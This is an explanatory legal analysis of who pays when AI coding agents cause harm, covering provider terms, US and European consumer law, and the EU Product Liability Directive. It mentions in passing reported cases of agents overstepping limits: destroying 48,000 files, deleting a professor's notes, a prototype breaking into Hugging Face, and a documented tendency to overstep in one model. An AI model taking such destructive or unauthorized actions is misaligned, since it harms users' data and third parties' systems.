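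Most people harmed by a coding agent will not be able to cite a breach of the AI Act's main safety requirements, because those requirements do not apply to the agent. A court can still find that the tool maker was careless not to require confirmation before a deletion, even though the Act did not mandate it.

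## Warranty disclaimers and liability caps in software contracts

Almost everyone who uses a coding agent has accepted a contract that limits what its maker owes them, even if the maker was careless. Under the business terms for Claude Code, a firm that loses $60,000 can recover at most what it paid over the past year. American courts usually enforce such limits between businesses. The limits are much weaker against European consumers, and they don't bind people who never agreed to them.

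### What each clause does

A warranty disclaimer removes promises about how well the software works, including those the law often implies when the contract doesn't state them. In the United States, for example, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary use. A company that sells software "as is" withholds that promise. If an AI agent sold this way deletes a customer's database, the customer will struggle to show that the company broke the contract, but may still have a negligence claim.

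An exclusion of consequential loss limits the kinds of loss a claimant can recover. Direct losses, such as the cost of restoring a database, follow from the failure itself. Consequential losses, such as a deal that fell through during an outage, depend more on the claimant's circumstances. A liability cap then limits the total the company must pay for the remaining losses.

Suppose that $20,000 of the firm's $60,000 loss was spent on restoring the database and the other $40,000 was lost business. If the disclaimer defeats the claim, the firm gets nothing. If the claim survives, the exclusion removes the $40,000, and a cap of one year's fees cuts the remaining $20,000 to $2,400. If the restoration had cost only $1,500, the firm would get $1,500, because that is below the cap.

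### The terms for Claude Code and Codex

According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, the consumer terms cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, while the commercial terms cover it on the Team and Enterprise plans or through the API. A self-employed programmer on a Pro plan therefore has the same contract as a hobbyist.

What users can demand also depends on where they live. The American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is much harsher than the British one. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) do not apply in Europe, where individuals accept OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. Businesses accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which Hua and colleagues date to June 2025, or OpenAI's Services Agreement, shown below in its May 2025 version.

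| Contract | Date | Promise about quality | Excluded losses | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individuals in the US | October 2025 | None | All damages, direct or indirect | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claude Code, individuals in the UK | October 2025 | Only what the law requires | Unforeseeable losses and business losses | Six months' fees or £100, whichever is greater |
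| Claude Code, businesses | June 2025 | None | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | 12 months' fees |
| Codex, individuals in the US | January 2026 | None | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Codex, individuals in Europe | Undated | Reasonable skill and care | Some unforeseeable losses | None for private use |
| Codex, businesses | May 2025 | Works largely as documented | Indirect losses, including lost profits | 12 months' fees |

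Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the rest of Europe closely resembles the British version, with a floor of €100. GitHub's general terms of November 2020, which for years also covered individual users of Copilot, set no maximum sum but excluded lost profits and lost data.

Warranty disclaimers are normal across the industry. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, and none promised any level of performance or accuracy, even to paying customers. A consumer who dislikes these terms would therefore gain little by switching to another large provider.

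OpenAI promises business customers that its services will work largely as documented. If the documentation stated that a sandbox stops the agent from deleting files outside the project, and the agent deleted them anyway, a business customer could claim that OpenAI broke the contract. Such promises also give companies a reason to word their documentation cautiously, as Cursor did when it warned that its allowlist was not a security guarantee.

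Users get even less protection for beta features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for them under its business agreement. A firm that gives a beta feature access to its live database therefore takes on nearly all of the risk.

### Responsibility for the agent's actions

The same contracts divide responsibility for what the agent does, and decide who pays if an outsider sues.

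| Contract | The user's stated responsibility | Outsiders' claims the user must cover | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, individuals in the US | All of the agent's actions | Any claim arising from their use | Courts in San Francisco |
| Claude Code, individuals in the UK | All of the agent's actions | No general duty | UK courts |
| Claude Code, businesses | Account activity; checking outputs before use | Claims about inputs or prohibited uses | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin |
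| Codex, individuals in the US | Probably the agent's actions | None, unless the user is a business | Arbitration or small claims court |
| Codex, individuals in Europe | Probably the agent's actions | None, unless the user is a business | Local courts |
| Codex, businesses | Account activity and all use of outputs | Claims about content, the customer's own applications or misuse | Arbitration |

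OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features", including purchases. The clause does not name Codex but probably covers it, because a coding agent fits the description. The terms also require users to give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review what the agent does.

Anthropic warns individual users that actions may not "operate as you intended" and tells them not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy. This advice is sensible for text, which a user can check before using it, but a deletion has already happened by the time the user can check it. The advice also fits poorly with the product's design, which now makes automated review the default on individual plans. Pandit and colleagues similarly object that users must answer for AI outputs without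 any information about how the model works or any control over it.

A clause that makes the user responsible for the agent does not by itself release the company from liability for its own negligence. California law governs both companies' American terms, and California courts expect such a release to be clear and explicit. The companies mostly rely on separate limits on liability, several of which expressly mention negligence.

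An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if an outsider makes a claim against them. If an American hobbyist's agent gets into the stranger's systems and the stranger sues Anthropic for the $15,000, the consumer terms let Anthropic ask the hobbyist to pay that sum and Anthropic's lawyers' fees. If the same agent destroyed the hobbyist's own files, Anthropic would owe a $20-a-month subscriber at most $120. The hobbyist could therefore owe 125 times as much as Anthropic, before lawyers' fees. A court might well refuse to enforce such a one-sided indemnity against a consumer. OpenAI asks only businesses for a similar one.

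Business customers get one valuable indemnity in return. Anthropic will defend them against claims that their paid use of the service infringes intellectual property, and its liability cap does not apply to that promise. OpenAI makes a comparable promise. Neither company offers to cover a business whose own customers sue it over a deleted database.

A Cursor customer like PocketOS has no contract with the developer of the underlying model, but a tool maker can extend its warranty disclaimer and liability cap to its suppliers. OpenAI's terms do this, so a user may not be able to avoid those limits by suing a supplier instead.

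### What the firm and the hobbyist can recover

The figures below are the most each claimant could recover under the terms as written. They assume a one-year subscription unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Calculation | Maximum | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, either business contract | 12 × $200 | $2,400 | 4% |
| Firm, three months after subscribing | 3 × $200 | $600 | 1% |
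| Firm, beta feature from Anthropic | Lesser of $1,000 and $2,400 | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| Firm, beta feature from OpenAI | No liability | $0 | 0% |
| Hobbyist in the US, Claude Code | Greater of 6 × $20 and $100 | $120 | 13% |
| Hobbyist in the US, Codex | Greater of 12 × $20 and $100 | $240 | 27% |
| Hobbyist in Europe, Codex | No cap | $900 | 100% |

It is doubtful that the hobbyist could recover the $120, because Anthropic's American terms exclude direct damages as well as indirect ones. Read literally, the terms leave no damages for the cap to limit, so the $120 matters only if a court refuses to apply the exclusion.

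Whether the hobbyist can collect the $240 from OpenAI depends on how a court classifies the cost of recovering the photos. OpenAI could call it a loss of data, which its terms exclude. The hobbyist could answer that the exclusion covers only indirect losses, and that paying to recover deleted files is a direct result of the deletion. The firm could make the same argument about Anthropic's business terms, which list lost data as an example of indirect damage. It has less need to win, because even $3,000 of undisputed direct loss would exceed the cap on its claim.

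Pursuing these sums can cost more than they are worth. A hobbyist in Ohio who uses Claude Code would have to sue in San Francisco to recover $120. OpenAI requires arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case, but users can still go to small claims court, and they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. OpenAI also forbids class actions, but if at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers bring much the same claim within 90 days, the arbitration service handles the claims in batches of up to 50, with one set of fees per batch. That could help if a faulty update deleted many people's photos.

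The firm's customer has no contract with the tool maker, so what it can recover depends on its contract with the firm. If the customer pays $1,000 a year and that contract has a similar cap, it can recover $1,000 of its $8,000 loss. If the firm has no cap and ten customers each lose $8,000, the firm could owe them $80,000 while recovering at most $2,400 from the tool maker. A small software company that gives an agent access to customers' data should compare the limits in both contracts before anything goes wrong.

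The stranger never agreed to a liability cap, so it can ask for the full $15,000 if it has a valid claim against the tool maker or whoever ran the agent. However, having no contract puts it at a disadvantage when asking for records.

### When American courts set the terms aside

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted, governs sales of goods. Section 2-316 lets a seller disclaim implied warranties. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous, although phrases such as "as is" normally suffice too. Anthropic tells American consumers that it uses capital letters in the disclaimer section of its terms "to make sure that you see it", so a claimant is unlikely to defeat these disclaimers by arguing that they were hidden.

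A disclaimer protects a seller less when the seller has made a specific promise. If a company states that its agent always asks before deleting a folder, a general disclaimer cannot simply cancel that statement. The buyer still has to show that the statement was part of the deal, and companies often add a clause saying that the written contract is the entire agreement. A dated copy of the page where the statement appeared can help a user who relied on it.

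Section 2-719 lets the parties limit what a buyer can recover, with two main exceptions. First, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies if a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose", typically because the seller promised only to repair a machine and then could not. A cap on damages is harder to challenge on this ground, because the seller can always pay it. Second, a court can reject an exclusion of consequential loss that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The section presumes an exclusion is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when the loss is commercial, which favors the tool maker over the firm.

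It is uncertain whether Article 2 applies to coding agents. Courts have often treated software on a disk as goods, but many treat access to software over the internet as a service. Claude Code has features of both, since the user installs the harness and the model runs on a remote server. If a court treats the whole arrangement as a service, the claimant loses the UCC's implied warranties. Ordinary contract law still applies, including its own rule against unconscionable terms.

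In California, a claimant who argues that a contract is unconscionable has to show that both its terms and the way it was made were unfair, although more unfairness in one can make up for less in the other. A hobbyist can easily show that the contract was made unfairly, because nobody negotiates a $20 subscription. Unfair terms are harder to show, since low caps are common and a court may think them reasonable at that price. The duty to indemnify Anthropic without limit looks more vulnerable than the cap.

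California also restricts how far a company can limit its liability for its own serious misconduct. Its courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury either, even if it leaves the victim some compensation. The decision does not invalidate caps on damages for ordinary breaches of contract.

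Under OpenAI's business agreement, the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms contain no such exception, so its customers have to rely on the general law. In both cases the customer would need strong evidence. One bad decision by a model is unlikely to be enough, particularly if the developer had tested its safeguards and they blocked most dangerous commands. The customer would have a better case if the developer knew that a new version was deleting files outside project folders and kept distributing it.

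### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike is the best-known test of a liability cap after a mass software failure. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, which would be less than 2% of the losses Delta claimed.

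Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. To avoid the contract's liability limits, Delta argued that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent and had committed computer trespass by installing the update without permission. CrowdStrike replied that Delta was presenting a contract dispute as something else to escape the limits it had agreed to.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to proceed, including the claims for gross negligence and trespass. She cited Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether Delta could recover more than the cap.

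Delta's case still suggests which agent failures could threaten a liability cap. If a tool maker released a harness update that switched off approvals for every user, and a single test would have revealed the fault, a claimant could make much the same argument as Delta. The argument fits a model's mistake less well. If an agent deletes a live database once in 100,000 sessions, the company could test it carefully and never see the failure, so the deletion alone is poor evidence of gross negligence.

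Delta's claim also shows how much the size of the loss matters. An airline that has lost hundreds of millions can pay lawyers for years to argue about an exception, but the firm could spend its entire $60,000 before getting a ruling like Judge Ellerbe's.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

Under European law, by contrast, a consumer cannot sign away certain rights. The EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies to standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the trader performs badly. Pandit and colleagues argue that the AI services' terms are probably imbalanced and not in good faith. This is their analysis rather than a court's finding, but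 the list supports it.

An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract usually remains in force. The EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts must not rewrite an unfair term into a fairer one. A court that finds a €100 cap unfair must therefore disregard it rather than raise it to €500, and the hobbyist can claim the whole loss under national law. This gives companies a reason to write moderate terms.

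The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires digital products to have the features and performance, including security, that consumers can reasonably expect. A trader can offer less only if it specifically tells the consumer which quality is missing and the consumer separately and expressly accepts that. A general "as is" clause is not enough. With a subscription, the trader normally also has to prove that the product met the required standard during the subscription, provided the consumer helps find out whether their own computer caused the problem.

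The directive's remedies are less useful to the hobbyist. The company has to fix the service, and if it doesn't, the consumer can get a price reduction or end the contract. These remedies apply to the $20 subscription, not the $900 spent on recovering photos. Whether the consumer can also claim damages depends on national law.

OpenAI appears to have written its European terms with these rules in mind. It promises private users reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when they signed up. Its warnings to supervise its agents could help a hobbyist, because after giving them it would be hard for OpenAI to call a mistaken deletion unforeseeable. But the 12-month cap and the exclusion of lost data still apply to anyone who uses the service for business. A freelancer who loses a client's files could recover $240, while a hobbyist with the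 same subscription could recover the whole loss.

Anthropic's European terms prohibit business use and exclude business losses. They do not cap liability where the law forbids a cap, which they say includes breaches of the consumer's right to services of satisfactory quality. A European hobbyist should therefore not accept the €100 cap as final.

Section 46 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 provides a remedy that closely matches the hobbyist's case. It applies when digital content that a trader supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage. The consumer can ask the trader to repair the damage or pay compensation. The hobbyist's photos and the installed program are both digital content. If the tool maker cannot restore the photos, the hobbyist can ask for the cost of recovery.

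It is hard to show that reasonable care would have prevented the deletion. That is easier if the harness let the agent erase thousands of files outside its project without asking, and harder if the hobbyist had switched off the safeguards. The tool maker might also argue that the online model is a service, but the Act requires reasonable care and skill for services too, and the company cannot exclude that duty.

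Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company can limit its liability for section 46 claims, which cover damage to a consumer's device or digital content, only if the limit is fair. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the UK accept responsibility for foreseeable losses from its negligence but cap most claims at six months' fees or £100. A court could find that cap unfair if an agent wrongly deletes a consumer's files and the foreseeable loss is several times the cap. The consumer could bring the claim in a local small claims court without a lawyer.

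The firm gets little of this protection. Both EU directives cover only consumers. UK and German courts can also review some standard terms between businesses, but Anthropic's contract with European businesses specifies Irish law and arbitration in Dublin, which makes those rules hard to use. The EU's new product liability rules override contractual limits, but only for the people and losses they cover.

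### Are the caps fair?

Sellers can make a reasonable case for liability caps. A tool maker charges the same price to someone organising recipes and to a company whose database is worth millions, and it usually cannot tell which files matter. The user knows, and can back them up or buy insurance. If the seller had to cover every loss in full, careful users with little to lose would pay for careless ones with a lot at stake.

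A seller also faces the risk that one fault will harm many people at once. If a bad update cost a million hobbyists $900 each, full compensation would come to $900 million. An insurer can handle scattered accidents more easily than a million simultaneous claims.

But low prices do not justify every low cap. If one hobbyist in 1,000 lost $900 each year, full compensation would cost 90 cents per subscriber, compared with $240 in fees. If one firm in 1,000 lost $60,000, it would cost $60 per firm, or 2.5% of each firm's fees. If one firm in 100 lost that much, it would cost $600 per firm, a quarter of the fees. Whether a cap is fair therefore depends heavily on how often agents cause serious losses. The companies can estimate this better than their customers can, and they could publish the figures.

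The argument about what users can prevent is only partly convincing. A backup would have prevented most of the firm's $60,000 loss, and it is fair to expect the firm to keep one. But the seller controls the harness, the default settings and the updates. Under the contract, a deletion that costs the firm $60,000 costs the seller at most $2,400, so the seller has much less financial reason to prevent it than if it had to cover the full loss. Fear of bad publicity gives the seller some additional reason, and a company may pay more than it owes out of goodwill, but both favor customers who can attract attention.

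The companies make uncapped intellectual property promises to business customers, even though copyright claims are hard to predict. This also weakens the claim that sellers cannot accept large and uncertain risks. A promise covering deletions could be narrower. For example, the seller could accept liability of up to ten times the yearly fees when its agent deletes data despite an explicit instruction not to. The firm would then recover up to $24,000, or 40% of its loss, and the seller would owe nothing extra for mistakes the user had approved.

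Hua and colleagues propose a more automatic version, in which the provider sets money aside and pays a fixed sum whenever the agent breaks a stated rule, such as never taking a destructive action without permission. The user would not have to prove carelessness, and would win if the provider failed to produce the session's records within three days. The payment would still not depend on the size of the loss, so a firm with $60,000 at stake would want to know the sum before relying on it.

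## The EU Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for certain harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. If an AI agent deletes a European hobbyist's photos, the hobbyist may then have a claim that no contract can cap. The Directive compensates only natural persons, not firms, and excludes data used for work.

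The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law written with physical goods in mind. Lawyers argued about whether software was a product under that law, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new Directive's articles are binding. The numbered recitals before them explain what the legislators meant. Courts use these recitals to interpret the articles but cannot treat them as separate rules.

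### Which countries have adopted it

The Directive's original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) extended coverage to products placed on the market on that date.

Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law (transpose it) by 9 December. At least four had done so by early December: Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany. Most countries' positions in the table come from a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the later news about Germany and Austria comes from Januschewsky.

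| Country | Progress |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted on 16 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Adopted on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Adopted on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Adopted on 8 October 2026 and published on 27 October |
| Austria | Ministry draft only; no government bill by 4 December |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bills in parliament in late summer |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Sweden | Drafts in late summer |
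| Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | First steps, but no published draft, in late summer |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known progress in late summer |

Some of the countries with drafts may have passed them since. If a government misses the deadline, a claimant cannot sue a company directly under the Directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording allows. If that fails, the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state, but few people would do that over $900.

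### Software, and the code an agent writes

Article 4 counts software as a product. Under recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs as an online service, so Europeans can avoid the American argument about whether a coding agent is goods or a service. The harness on the hobbyist's laptop and the model on the developer's server are both software. The Directive also covers products that a business supplies without charge, which includes free plans.

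Open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An agent that a volunteer gives away would normally qualify. A harness that a company publishes to help sell access to its model probably would not. If a company builds the volunteer's code into a paid product, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

Liability for code that an agent writes is less clear. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example, along with e-books. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product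 because the error was in the advice, not the physical paper.

Suppose the hobbyist asks the agent to sort a folder of photos and it runs a command that deletes them. The agent is a product and its own operation destroyed the photos, so the exclusion for source code is irrelevant. If the agent instead only writes a script, which deletes the photos when the hobbyist runs it a week later, the tool maker can argue that it supplied information, like the newspaper's advice. The hobbyist can answer that the defective product is the agent, and that a coding agent that writes destructive scripts is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The recital does not clearly address products whose output is source code. A court could accept either argument, but the tool maker's is stronger if the hobbyist had a real chance to read the script first.

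An agent often both writes code and runs it. The Claude Code agent that destroyed 48,000 files reportedly wrote the faulty script and ran it. The exclusion should not protect a tool maker in such a case, because the agent carried out the deletion. A log can establish whether the agent or the user issued the command.

Anyone who builds agent-written code into an app and supplies the app commercially may also become a manufacturer. Januschewsky makes his own tools with Claude Code and plans to start testing his first app for other people in mid-December. If a defect in that app wiped a tester's private files, he could be liable even if Claude had written all the code.

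### Which losses count

Article 5 gives the right to compensation to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product, even if they didn't buy it. If the hobbyist's sister kept her own photos on the same computer, she could claim for them. An insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim, and national law may let a consumer organisation act for many victims together.

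The kind of loss matters as much as who suffered it.

| Loss | Position under Article 6 and the recitals |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Covered |
| Damage to property used at home, or for both home and work | Covered |
| Damage to property used only for work | Excluded |
| Damage to the defective product itself | Excluded |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Covered |
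| Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly | Excluded |
| A leak of private data | Excluded, though the GDPR may help |
| Pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury or damage | Excluded |

The last exclusion matters for agents that shop or make payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) compares the Directive with an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. If the agent pays the wrong person, the Directive does not require the agent's seller to repay the money.

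The Directive requires full compensation for the material losses it covers. It removes the old law's €500 deduction for property damage, which makes small claims like the hobbyist's more worthwhile.

National law determines whether the hobbyist can also be compensated for distress over lost photos. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Germany's bill left this to general civil law, which mostly reserves such compensation for harm to a person's body, health or freedom. A German hobbyist could therefore get back the $900 spent on data recovery, but probably little or nothing for photos the recovery service could not restore.

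### Work data, backups and William Baude

The Directive covers damage to property used for both work and private purposes, but not the loss of data used for both. An owner can claim for a laptop used for work and at home if a defective desk lamp sets fire to it, but not for a spreadsheet of household bills and freelance invoices that an agent deletes. According to Recital 22, the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

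The Directive does not specify whether a court should judge professional use by file, folder or whole disk. Judging each file separately seems fairest, because one invoice should not defeat a claim for thousands of family photos. Suppose a tenth of the hobbyist's files were pictures for a small online shop. If the recovery service charged by volume, the private share of the $900 would be $810. If it charged a flat fee for the disk, the hobbyist would have paid $900 to recover the private photos alone and could reasonably claim all of it.

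The exclusion leaves out much of the harm that coding agents cause, since many people use them mainly for work. It also gives hobbyists a reason to record their purpose, because a tool maker may point to a folder called "portfolio" to argue that family photos were business data.

Claude deleted notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who recovered them through Dropbox, an online storage service. If EU law had applied, Article 6 would have ruled out compensation for any notes he used for teaching or research, even if he also kept private thoughts in the same files.

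If the notes were purely private, Baude would have to show a material loss. Under recital 20, deleting data does not automatically cause such a loss if the owner can retrieve it at no cost, for example from a backup. Dropbox restored his notes, so he could claim only what he paid for the restoration, if anything. National rules on damages would determine whether he could also claim for an evening spent checking the restored files.

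This is a sensible way to measure compensation, but it means manufacturers benefit from their customers' caution. If a faulty update deleted the photos of 100 hobbyists who had no backups, the manufacturer would owe them $90,000 in total. If 90 of them had free backups, it would owe only the other ten, for a total of $9,000.

### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a particular user's unusual expectations do not matter. Poor performance alone, such as an agent writing slow code, does not make a product defective.

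The court must consider how the manufacturer presents the product and how people can be expected to use it, including foreseeable carelessness. Claude Code's users had been approving nearly every prompt, so a manufacturer that relies on approval prompts should expect many users to approve a dangerous command without reading it. According to recital 31, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a tool maker could not defend an agent that erases family photos merely by having told users to check its work.

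Recital 32 comes closest to addressing AI agents directly. It would keep a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" liable for harmful behaviour. On a broad reading, that covers nearly all unexpected harmful behaviour by a language model. But Article 7 itself refers to a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after its release, and most coding agents run on models that do not change between versions. Their surprising actions usually come from abilities the model already had at release.

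A narrower reading of the recital is more convincing. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that nobody programmed the agent to delete the photos, but the claimant must still show a defect. Otherwise every mistake by an agent would be a defect, and there would be no need to ask what safety the public can expect.

It is still unsettled how many mistakes the public has to tolerate. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to decide which software errors justify compensation. If an agent deletes a private folder once in 100,000 sessions, the tool maker can argue that nobody expects perfection and that its classifier stops more dangerous commands than users do. The hobbyist can answer that ordinary software has long asked for confirmation before deleting files or moved them to a recycle bin, so an agent should not permanently erase thousands of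 photos without either safeguard. The hobbyist's argument is strong for a mass deletion outside the project folder, but it would be weaker if the agent had overwritten one file in a folder it had been asked to reorganise.

A finding that one copy of a program is defective could help many other users. Under recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a harness version contains the same code, so if one copy lacks a confirmation step, they all do. A model's bad decision is harder to generalise from because it may depend on the conversation.

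A later improvement does not by itself prove that an earlier version was defective, so tool makers can add a confirmation step after an accident without conceding the case.

### Whom the hobbyist can sue

Article 8 makes a product's manufacturer liable, including a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product. ActuIA points out that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if another company developed it. For Claude Code, Anthropic is the manufacturer of both the harness and the model.

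With an agent like Cursor, the hobbyist could sue its maker, Anysphere, for the whole product and possibly the model developer for a defective component. The model developer could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the design of the software around the model or from Anysphere's instructions, such as a system prompt that told the model never to ask questions. That defence would not help Anysphere, which is liable for the whole product, including any component it chose to integrate.

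If both companies are liable, the hobbyist can recover the full $900 from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. An outsider's mistake does not reduce what they owe, so a tool maker could not pay less by showing that a storage company had also made deletion too easy. Even when a long chain of companies is involved, the injured person no longer has to wait for them to agree on who is to blame.

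Many agents come from outside the EU, in which case a claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI serve European consumers through Irish subsidiaries, which would probably count as importers if they are not manufacturers themselves. A smaller American tool maker that sells directly from its website may have no such subsidiary, so a claimant who wins the case could still have difficulty collecting damages.

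### Evidence the claimant can get

The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 9 makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The order can cover trade secrets, with measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the defendant to organise scattered records into an understandable document, which would help when an agent's log runs to several thousand lines.

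National rules will differ. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order companies to compile new documents, while Finland's rules out fines for companies that refuse. The Directive does not harmonise disclosure by third parties, so the hobbyist may need a separate national procedure to get records from a storage company that is not a defendant.

The right to disclosure also applies only once the claimant is in court. A model developer that deletes its records after 30 days may have nothing left to disclose by then. The defendant can request evidence too, so a hobbyist who deletes the local transcript after starting the case could damage an otherwise good claim.

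Article 10 adds several rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts until the other side disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
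| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The presumption for obvious malfunctions may suit the hobbyist best. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. An agent that deletes a photo folder when asked to rename the pictures looks similar. The comparison is weaker if the user asked it to free up disk space, because deletion was then part of the job and the question is whether the agent chose the wrong files.

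The presumption for difficult cases helps claimants when even the developer cannot explain why its model deleted a folder. Under recital 48, a claimant in an AI case only has to convince the court that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the system works inside or proving why its features make the case hard. The defendant can still rebut the presumption, for instance with a log showing that the user typed the delete command.

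### Defences and the hobbyist's own fault

Manufacturers have to prove their defences. A manufacturer normally avoids liability if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but this defence does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates under the manufacturer's control. If a manufacturer's update in March switches off an agent's approval prompts, the manufacturer cannot use this defence by showing that the version it sold in January was safe.

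A company can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could cover research prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face, even if one destroyed a private person's files. The defence is weaker if the company uses the prototype commercially in the EU, because that can count as putting it into service.

The development risk defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. A model developer might argue that nobody could predict the exact events that led to the deletion. The claimant can reply that the defect is a tendency to overstep, or the lack of protection against it, and that both were discoverable. Anthropic had already documented such a tendency in Claude Opus 4.6. The defence would fit a completely new kind of failure better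 than an agent's unnecessary destructive action. Germany keeps the defence for software, while Reed Smith reports that Finland plans to continue excluding it.

Under Article 13, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. One example in the recitals is someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A hobbyist who disabled every safeguard could lose part of the claim. If a court put a third of the blame on the hobbyist, the $900 would fall to $600.

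The tool maker cannot further reduce the hobbyist's $900 claim by contract, because Article 15 makes caps and exclusions ineffective against the injured person for claims under the Directive. A €100 cap in the consumer terms would therefore not apply, even if a court thought it fair. The hobbyist normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some slow-developing injuries.

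### Is an updated model a new product?

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor went on sale before 9 December, so their makers can argue that the tools fall under the old law, which still applies to older products. The hobbyist would then have a much weaker case, because that law deducts €500 from property claims and does not mention data.

Recitals 39 and 40 treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, including when the change is made by software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the Directive's starting date may bring an older product under its rules.

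Article 4 uses the threshold for a substantial modification set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change must meet two conditions to count as substantial. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also change the nature of a hazard, create a new one or increase the risk.

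Correcting an error message would meet neither condition. An update that lets an agent run terminal commands, when it could previously only suggest text, creates a new way to destroy files. Such an update probably makes the agent a new product, unless the first risk assessment had considered that risk.

Replacing the model is more debatable. A more capable model may take on longer tasks and do more damage before anyone notices, but the manufacturer can argue that it always planned to replace its models. If saying so in an old risk assessment were enough, a company could keep its agent under the 1985 rules for years. Courts should ask whether the assessment considered the particular change in risk. A more capable model that is no more dangerous would not meet the second condition anyway.

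The hobbyist may avoid that argument by focusing on the model. A model is software, so one that its developer first releases in the EU in January 2027 is arguably a new product, even if the harness dates from 2025. This approach would work best for a separately named model with new training, and less well for a small revision that keeps the old name. It would not help the hobbyist's claim if the defect lies only in the old harness.

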